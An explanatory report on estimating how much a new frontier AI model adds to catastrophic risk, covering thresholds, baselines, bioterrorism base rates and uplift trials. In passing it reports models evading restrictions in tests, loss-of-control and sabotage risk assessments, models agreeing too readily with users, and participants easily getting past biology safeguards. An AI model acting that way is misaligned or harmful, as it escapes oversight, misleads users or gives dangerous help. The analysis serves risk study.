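# How much a new frontier AI model adds to a very small risk of catastrophe

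## What does it mean to say that a new model raises catastrophic risk?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, currently the newest versions of systems such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Before developers release one, they test whether it could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or by acting on its own in ways that people cannot stop. Analysts generally regard such disasters as very unlikely in any one year. Someone who says that a new model "raises catastrophic risk" is therefore claiming that it makes a very unlikely event more likely. The claim means little unless they also say what counts as a catastrophe and what the world would have been like without the model.

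### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is an event that causes at least about 100,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That threshold is a convention, and some official and academic thresholds are far lower or higher. Under California's law on frontier AI, catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The British government's register of national risks starts at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. Scholars of global catastrophe use much higher thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), cites one proposal of 10 million deaths and another of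 a tenth of the world's population, which would now be about 800 million people.

One company can use very different thresholds for catastrophe at different times. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023 set the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm to many people. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet new laws, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model can raise the risk of an attack that kills 60 people without raising the risk of a pandemic, so a probability of catastrophe is close to useless unless the threshold is given with it.

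An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Very few catastrophes would be existential. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh collects, but it did not come close to causing human extinction.

### Baseline, marginal risk and uplift

The absolute risk is the total probability of a catastrophe once the model exists. The baseline is the situation used for comparison, such as a world without AI or a world with the models already released. The marginal risk is the difference between the absolute risk and the risk in the baseline, and the increment is the size of that difference, in percentage points or expected deaths a year.

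Public debate tends to focus on absolute risk. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of readers' alarm at "p(doom)", the probability that a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. The figures were 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Such a figure covers all AI systems, including ones that nobody has built yet. It does not show how much of the risk comes from a newly released model, which could account for a large part of the total or almost none of it.

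Developers work more with marginal risk than with absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this generally sensible in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London. They argue that nobody can measure a model's absolute risk with any confidence, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and the evidence about them is thin. But a tester can still compare two models, or people with a model and people without one.

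Testers usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they had before. OpenAI, for instance, asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help toward a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. California's legislators also wrote a baseline into their definition, which excludes the risk from information that anyone can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The answer can depend heavily on the baseline, since a model that looks dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 may look harmless compared with a model released last month.

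The practical reason has a problem. Comparing two models yields a ratio (novices succeed twice as often with the new one, say), but calculating the increment from that ratio also requires an estimate of the starting level, which Williams and colleagues consider hard to measure.

### Fivefold of what?

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.2% a year before a model's release and 1% a year after it. That is a fivefold increase, or 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose that the chance of human extinction from the same cause rises from one in a million a year to five in a million. That is also a fivefold increase, but it adds four in a million, or 0.0004 percentage points. The model adds one expected catastrophe every 125 years in the first case and one every 250,000 years in the second.

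A headline that a model "multiplies the risk by five" fits both cases, and so does a reassurance that the risk "remains low". Developers' own ratings are often just as ambiguous. In one risk assessment, Anthropic rated the overall risk from its model acting harmfully on its own as "Very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives the direction of the change but not its ratio or size. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader cannot tell from these two ratings whether the company has in mind something like the first invented case or the second.

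### Per year, per model, per century

A probability of catastrophe needs a stated period. Aviation regulators set the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, and Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes their success to empirical data and well-understood ways of failing. Frontier AI has neither, and there is no standard unit for its risk. Some writers give a risk per year, others per model or per century, and many "p(doom)" figures have no stated period.

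Yearly risks accumulate. If the chance of an event in a year is *p*, and stays the same as long as the event has not happened, then the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1% annual risk of catastrophe becomes a 9.6% risk over ten years, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all ten years is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. Adding the annual risks would give 10%, which is a good approximation while the numbers are small. A 0.2% annual risk becomes 2.0% over ten years. Over an 80-year lifetime, an annual risk of 0.2% becomes 15%, and 1% becomes 55%.

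The constant *p* in this formula is a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. Real hazard rates change over time, and a model's contribution may shrink as defences improve or grow as people learn what they can do with it. Using a single yearly figure for decades therefore assumes that the rate will stay constant.

Comparing a risk per year with a risk per century can mislead by a factor of a hundred. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes carry a risk of human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, and also the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pathogens over the coming century. The two look 29,000 times apart, but Ord's figure spread evenly over the century is about 1 in 3,000 a year, roughly 300 times the upper limit for natural causes. That gap is still very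 large, though it depends on Ord's judgement.

If risk is measured per model, the total risk grows with the number of releases. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event and note that two such models could double the probability. If four were released in one year and their failures were independent, that year's risk would be 3.9%.

### Expected deaths

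Analysts compare a likelier, smaller disaster with a rarer, larger one by multiplying each one's probability by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected number of deaths. Suppose the pandemic in the invented cases would kill a million people. Raising its annual probability by 0.8 percentage points then adds 8,000 expected deaths a year. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so raising its probability by four in a million adds 32,000. By this measure, the increase that looked negligible as a probability is four times as bad.

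Expected deaths are an average over possible histories, not a forecast. In the extinction case, no catastrophe happens in 999,995 of a million possible years. Any error in the factors also affects the product. If the true increment is four in a billion, expected deaths are 32, not 32,000.

Developers have made little public use of the measure. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that grades AI companies on safety, checked in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) whether five of them had expressed the risk they would tolerate as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 0% on that item, and xAI scored 50%. Anthropic has since come closer to using the measure. The risk model in its August 2026 report starts from "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" of misaligned models, according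 to the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

### Misuse and loss of control

A model can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. In misuse, it makes a person who wants to cause harm more capable of doing so. In loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. California's law covers both, and Anthropic assesses them separately. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) deals only with models that act on their own. It found the risk of actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

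Analysts assessing the risk of misuse can compare it with a historical record. States have run biological weapons programmes, and criminals attack computer systems every day. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's examples, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks. Analysts can ask how often such groups have tried, where they failed, and whether a model would have helped them past that point. The record is a starting point, but it is short and contains no engineered pandemic, so it only loosely constrains the answer.

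Loss of control has no such record. The Frontier Model Forum calls the risks from autonomous behaviour entirely novel, unlike weapons and cyber threats, which have precedents. Minor lapses, such as a model evading a restriction during a test, cannot substitute for a record, because nobody knows how often one would lead to mass death. Some researchers have looked for substitutes in history. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties, and rejects them all as too unlike an AI catastrophe. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) still used historical comparisons to estimate a probability between 5% and 60% that advanced AI would take control of the resources humans now control. He describes the work as rough and dependent on subjective judgement. A range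 that wide supports those who doubt that the risk can be estimated precisely, but it does not support treating the missing record as proof that the risk is negligible.

For misuse, the baseline risk without AI is above zero, so it makes sense to ask by what factor a model multiplies it. The risk of losing control of AI is zero in a world without AI, so a ratio to that baseline is meaningless. The added risk can then be expressed only as a difference in percentage points, unless the comparison is with earlier models.

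### Two positions on small increments

People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether a small increase in risk should worry anyone. On one view, a tiny risk is still tiny after being multiplied several times. If the yearly chance of extinction from some cause is one in a trillion, a model that makes it five times as likely adds four in a trillion, or about 0.03 expected deaths a year, so on this view other dangers deserve more attention. Statistical work on past disasters can produce baselines about this low. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits probability distributions to historical deaths in conflicts and finds an "astronomically low" yearly chance that a conflict would cause human extinction.

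This view is strongest for extinction and much weaker for an event that kills 100,000 people, which has happened many times. It also assumes that AI affects dangers that already exist. In *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that AI "merely" changes the likelihood of existing paths to extinction, and the other answered that a machine more intelligent than people could create new ones. If the second participant is right, a baseline drawn from past wars helps little, because the new model would add to that baseline risk rather than multiply it.

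The opposing view is that small increments matter because the loss is vast and because the increments add up. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees, arguing that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that the scale of some harms justifies attention to improbable scenarios. Some advocates also count the generations who would never be born, which makes the loss almost unlimited. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, objects that averting extinction mostly makes slightly better futures more likely, and does not necessarily make an astronomically good one much more likely. Another objection, in *High risk, low reward*, is that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, people who survived the present century could expect only about four more. Both objections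 concern future generations, so they do not affect the 32,000 expected deaths in the invented example, which counted only the 8 billion people now alive.

Whether small increments of risk add up depends partly on how high the risk already is. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* describes ten companies that each add 1% in a month, for a total of 10%, and points out that a developer can make any single increment look acceptable by taking smaller steps. A reader replied with a counterexample in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The probability of doom is then 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The reply is correct, but it depends on the high starting risk. If each developer instead has an independent 1% chance of causing disaster,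 the total rises from 1.99% with two developers to 2.97% with three, so the third adds almost a full percentage point.

Independence is the less plausible assumption, according to the essay's own footnote. Developers use similar technology, and if it is either safe for all of them or unsafe for all of them, the first model adds most of the risk and the tenth adds very little.

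## How likely is a catastrophe before the new model arrives?

To estimate how much a new model adds to the risk, analysts need to know the risk without it. For biological attacks, at least, they can count past cases. There have been many incidents and very few deaths.

### Attacks and accidental releases

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyzes attacks, plots and threats by non-state actors, using a University of Maryland database. It found 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. The 434 events involving chemical agents killed 965 people. About two-thirds of the biological events involved ricin, anthrax or botulinum toxin, which don't spread from person to person, so most of these events could not have started an epidemic even if they had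 succeeded.

Other counts differ widely, depending largely on whether the compilers include hoaxes and threats. *Going Viral*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, cites one database in which only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events from 1970 to 2019 were biological, and another with 107 biological incidents up to 2017. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a tally of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 "biocrimes" from 1990 to 2015, and finds that estimates of the overall frequency range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. The death tolls are small in all of these counts. In the tally of 42, the only deaths were the five caused by the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

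States have killed far more people. Counter Extremism Project's *Bioterrorism* puts deaths from deliberate releases over the past century at several tens of thousands, most of them caused by Japan in wartime. During the Second World War, the Japanese army poisoned more than 1,000 wells in Chinese villages to study cholera and typhus, according to Tin and colleagues. Infectious disease killed more than 500 million people in that century, so deliberate releases account for roughly one such death in ten thousand. On these figures, even Japan's wartime programme fell short of the 100,000-death threshold for a catastrophe.

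Accidents are harder to count, because governments and laboratories have reasons to hide them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives three examples: an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979, a suspected escape of the livestock disease foot-and-mouth in Britain in 2007, and possibly the "Russian flu" of 1977. If a laboratory or a vaccine trial started the 1977 outbreak, people have already caused a pandemic by mistake, although there is no evidence that a terrorist has ever caused one.

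### Natural epidemics kill far more people

Vasco Grilo estimates that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year from 1900 to 2023. At today's population, that would be about 2.4 million expected deaths a year. Tin and colleagues found 19 deaths over 31 years, or about 0.6 a year, so the epidemic figure is almost four million times as large.

The worst years account for most of the deaths behind averages like Grilo's. In his longer series, which starts in 1500 and includes a rough correction for unreported deaths, epidemics killed at least 0.1% of humanity in 31% of the years, and those years account for 94% of the deaths (as a share of population). COVID-19 alone had killed 6.7 million people by January 2023 according to official counts, and about 21 million according to estimates based on excess deaths (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *An illustrated history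 of the world’s deadliest epidemics*, 2023). Simulations by the Center for Global Development (2023), a research institute in Washington, put the chance of an event that deadly at 2–3% a year.

Anyone who states a baseline therefore has to say whether it includes natural epidemics. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year from engineered epidemics. Those same deaths would increase Grilo's 2.4 million by less than 0.1%, but would increase the recorded deaths from biological terrorism by more than three thousand times.

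The record of natural epidemics is also a reason not to read too much into the record of terrorism. Most deaths from epidemics come in exceptional years, so someone who had watched only ordinary years would badly underestimate the toll. Three decades of failed ricin plots could similarly lead people to underestimate the chance of one successful attack with a contagious virus.

### What a quiet record proves

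Statisticians have a rule for events that have not happened yet. If the yearly chance of an event is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which such a quiet run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial produces no cases of a feared side effect. The approximation works well when *n* is above about 30.

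No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War. With *n* = 80 the rule gives an upper bound of 3.75% a year, and the exact calculation gives 3.7%. The record is strong evidence against rates above that level. It does very little to separate the rates below it, as the chance of seeing 80 quiet years shows:

| Yearly chance of a terrorist-caused epidemic | Chance of 80 years without one | Expected deaths a year, if each epidemic kills a million people |
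|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 37,000 |
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 10 |

The last two rows differ a hundredfold in expected deaths, yet both predict the observed history almost perfectly. Righetti's starting estimate for attacks by individuals and very small groups, 0.15% a year, also fits that history well. Ruling it out by observation alone would take about 2,000 years without such an attack.

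A single best estimate requires an assumption as well as the record. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula that, applied here, adds two imaginary years to the count, one with an epidemic and one without. Eighty years without an epidemic then give a chance of 1 in 82, or 1.2%, for the next year. The 1 in that fraction is the imaginary epidemic, so an analyst who started from a different assumption would get a different answer from the same 80 years.

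*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly people looked, and how many cases they observed for how long, before taking comfort from a count of zero. The biological record is weak on both points. A large epidemic would be hard to miss, but its origin might not be obvious, as the argument over 1977 shows. Failed and abandoned plots are even easier to miss. Righetti notes that only about eight American incidents involving ricin have become public this century, or about 0.3 a year. Some specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

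The number of years to count is also doubtful, because the rule assumes that the risk was the same every year. For most of the past 80 years, the methods for building a virus in a laboratory either did not exist or were available to very few people. If only the last 20 years count, the upper bound rises to about 14% a year. The databases also end in 2020 or earlier, before the present generation of AI models, so they provide almost no evidence about a baseline that includes the models already released.

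The historical record is therefore consistent with a baseline risk very close to zero, but it is not enough to show that the risk is that low. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million has to argue for it from the difficulty of causing a catastrophe or the motives of the people who might try.

### The argument from unused ability

One such argument is that many people could presumably mount an attack but do not. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, and far more people have advanced biological training now than in 2001. Yet the anthrax letters of that year remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. If lack of skill were the main obstacle, attacks should have become more common as skill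 spread. They have not, which suggests that attacks are rare because few people want to carry one out. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

The rule of three applies to people as well as years. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could make a dangerous virus and get past the practical obstacles, with a 90% credible interval from 23,000 to 405,000. If that many had been capable in each of the past 20 years, the total would be about 1.8 million person-years. With no known release among them, the upper bound is about 1.7 attacks per million capable people a year. For comparison, the American homicide rate is between 50 and 80 per million people a year. The calculation depends on a disputed estimate of how many people are capable,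 and on someone having noticed any release that died out, but it gives an idea of how rare the intent to attack would have to be.

Most terrorists have good reasons not to want to spread a contagious disease. They want attention for a cause, and bombs or assassinations get it with much less work. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Righetti points out that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which spreads from person to person. The Combating Terrorism Center thinks COVID-19 probably discouraged most groups by showing that nobody could control where such a disease went.

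A few people have wanted to kill most of humanity. A Chicago group called RISE sought biological weapons for this purpose in the 1970s and planned to repopulate the Earth with environmentalists. Doomsday cults and some extreme anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, have similar aims. An attacker acting alone also has fewer allies they would want to spare.

People who worry about AI agree that few people intend to carry out an attack, but argue that this is why skill matters, since an attack needs both intent and skill in the same person or group. According to Transformer, people with the motive rarely also have the expertise and resources. The anthrax letters may be an exception, because the FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. If a model gives the skill to people who lack it, some of them will already have the motive, so the number of dangerous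 people will rise even if no one becomes more malicious.

Righetti's figures show how large that effect could be. He estimates that about 150,000 people have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack, and that about 0.3 per million of them would try in any year. Another 20 million or so have the money but only a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and he assumes they are ten times less likely to try, at 0.03 per million. On these estimates, someone in the first group would try once every 22 years on average, and someone in the second about once every 20 months, because the second group is more than a hundred times larger. Nearly all of those in the second group who tried today would fail. A model that helped them succeed would matter even though hardly anyone in the group wants to do harm.

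That reply depends on the rates of intent, which are the weakest numbers in the calculation. For each group, Righetti gives a range from a tenth of his estimate to at least ten times it. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed also worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist starts much closer to success than a novice, so giving the virologist a little help could matter more than giving the novice a lot.

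Another weakness of the argument from unused ability is that skill and intent are hard to separate in the record. People tend not to attempt what they expect to fail at. As Righetti observes, someone who thinks a weapon would take a year and have a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Some apparent lack of intent may therefore be a lack of confidence, and a model that made the task look easier would then increase both the number of people able to attack and the number willing to try. Trained biologists are evidence against this explanation, since they have more reason for confidence and still almost never attack. But they are an unusual group, with careers to lose and years of supervision behind them, so their restraint may not predict how other people with the same ability would behave.

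### Why loss of control has no starting rate

None of these methods works for loss of control. The rule of three applies only to years in which the event could have happened. Earlier AI systems could not plan over long periods or act outside narrow tasks, so they could not have escaped human control in any lasting way. The decades in which they caused no catastrophe are therefore not evidence of safety.

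If we start counting at the end of 2022, when the first widely used chatbot appeared, we have about four years without a catastrophe. The exact version of the calculation then rules out only yearly rates above 53%. Even that assumes that the systems of 2022 were as dangerous as those of 2026, though each generation of models is in effect a new technology with its own short record.

Today's risk from loss of control would not exist without AI, and almost all of it has arisen in the past ten years, because a decade ago no system came close to the necessary abilities. Models already in use may have contributed most of this risk, so a newly released model's share has to be considered separately. Estimates of both the total risk and the new model's share have to be based on tests of what the systems can do and judgements about how they would behave.

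## How much do models help people with dangerous work?

The most direct way to measure uplift for misuse is an experiment in which some people have a model and others do the same work without one. Few such uplift trials exist, and their results differ widely. People with a model have scored two and a half times as high as people without one at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but novices with models did no better than those without at completing the kind of laboratory work needed to make such a weapon.

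### How an uplift trial works

The organisers assign participants to groups at random. If people could choose, the keenest or most technically confident might pick the model, and nobody could tell whether they succeeded because of the model or their own ability. The control group normally keeps internet access, since an attacker without AI could still read papers and watch videos. If the control group had no internet access, the model's measured benefit would include help that people could have got from a search engine.

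Organisers cannot ethically ask students to build a dangerous virus, so they choose harmless work that takes similar skills. This work is easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants have a stocked laboratory and do not need to hide or to spread anything afterwards. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that the operational side of developing a bioweapon is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test.

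### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The organisers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers randomly gave 77 of them the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in addition to the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

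Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them are the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

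The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the work began, the team publicly registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It later lowered the yield required for virus production, but the analysts did not yet know who was in which group.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

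| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus particles (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main result. Four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. In an essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, a co-author of the trial says the result surprised most of the specialists who had tried to forecast it.

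The model group did slightly better by most other measures. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people in the model group than in the other group reached the stage, and the model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of those without. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and each extra test is another chance of a false positive.

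To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The team added this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks. It is therefore weaker evidence than the measure registered in advance, but it suggests that a small benefit is more likely than none.

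### What so small a trial can exclude

Four successes with models and five without are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. But it is very hard to reconcile with a fivefold uplift, which would have meant about 25 successes in the model group instead of four.

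The team had expected success to be much more common. It planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and at those rates 75 people in each group would have been enough. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates without and with models. The 8.6 comes from the trial's own standards, which were a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the planned rates, the formula gives 72. But if *p*₁ is 6.6%, as in the actual control group, detecting a doubling takes about 350 people in each group. Detecting an increase of 1.42 times takes about 1,600.

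Hong and colleagues' own calculation leads to the same conclusion. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

A few able people also had a large influence on the result. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the core tasks. Four people in one group and five in the other did so, compared with the roughly two per group expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. This suggests that the same talented or persistent people tended to do well at everything. Random assignment divides such people evenly on average, but with so few of them the split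 can easily be uneven. Active Site likewise warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The upper limit is the most useful number for estimating risk. Mid-2025 models probably did not make the average novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to complete this work. In the control group, five complete novices did all three core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet to help them, although they had a stocked laboratory and did not have to join the steps into one continuous process. According to METR's essay, specialists had previously disagreed about how much novices could do unaided.

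The comparison with internet users measures how much a model helps relative to having no AI model. To find out how much a new model adds to the ones people already use, researchers would need a third group using last year's model. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and says that adding another model is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. But if the number of participants stayed the same, each group would be smaller, and the difference between two successive models is probably harder to detect than the difference between a model and none.

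### Planning trials and red teams

Most uplift trials have tested planning on paper, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with its model Claude Opus 4 and others with only the internet. The plans written with the model scored 2.53 times as high. Active Site's participants could also use Claude Opus 4, so a stronger model cannot explain the larger effect in Anthropic's trial.

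The two trials differed mainly in what they counted. A plan earns partial credit, so one that gets most steps right scores well even if its remaining error would ruin the attempt. Anthropic had reported earlier in 2025 that even the best plan from a similar exercise contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Active Site's main measure gave no partial credit. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, the model group was ahead in their trial too. The two results do not strictly conflict, since 2.53 is just inside the range that the laboratory trial could not exclude.

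Anthropic has since tested people with more training. Its 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, so the model group scored 1.7 times as high. Nobody in either group produced a fully viable plan. In an earlier, different test of Claude Opus 4.5, also with PhD-level biologists, the ratio was 1.97.

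The lower ratio does not show that the newer model helps less, because the tasks were different and a ratio also depends on how well people do without help. If the control group scores 0.37, even a perfect score of 1 in the group using the model would give a ratio of only 2.7. Novices who score 0.1 without help could improve tenfold. Ratios from trials with experts are therefore not directly comparable to ratios from trials with novices.

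Developers also run red-team exercises, in which specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from a model. According to Transformer, Google's exercise with Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4.6 found that models generally speed up experts but confuse novices. The models agreed too readily with users' suggestions, left out details and showed poor strategic judgement. A novice may spend a week acting on a bad suggestion that an expert could catch and ask the model to correct. Red-team exercises usually have no control group, so they can show how a model fails but can't measure how much it helps. Writing about Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

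### Why the results disagree

Written tests give the most alarming results. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* in April 2025. Two months later, Active Site gave o3 to its novices, who did no better overall than people searching the web.

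Users miss much of the benefit a model could give them. Later models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test when they answered alone, but novices who used models scored only 28%, about half as much, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices still beat the virologists' average.

The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial limited to written and computer work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, and 47 people with programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each. Across the tests, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. A model that can answer correctly helps a great deal when the whole task is to produce an answer, even if the user gets only part of the benefit.

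A novice in a laboratory has to know what to ask and when to doubt the answer. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Part of their work was judging by eye whether cells were healthy, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture. The heaviest users did no better at cell culture than the others. The groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

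Most written tests leave out the physical work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) scores models' plans for assembling DNA in a computer simulation, and it acknowledges that this does not measure whether a model improves results in the lab. It also notes that the test could underrate models because it gives them one fixed request, whereas a scientist would answer a model's questions and report back on what went wrong.

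Many people concluded from the Active Site trial that novices failed because they lacked "tacit knowledge", the know-how that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to put into words. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that this barrier is weaker than it sounds. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group learned to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher. But fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at virus production, even with staff on hand to supply the materials.

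A trial can also overstate or understate how much a model helps, depending on whether its safeguards are on. Active Site tested models without the filters that normally catch dangerous biological questions, so filters do not explain why the trial found no large effect. The trial shows roughly how much help someone could get from a model whose filters had failed, and it may overstate the help from a public product with working filters. But filters do not always work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses from models with their safeguards on.

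### What newer models could change

No one appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The best evidence of what one might find comes from the records of the 2025 trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how a team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The team concentrated on DNA assembly, the only one of the five tasks at which the model group did worse.

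To succeed, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which takes reading and reasoning rather than dexterity. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested a mixture of right and wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 56 completed the task, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Fewer failures therefore happened at the bench than that count suggested.

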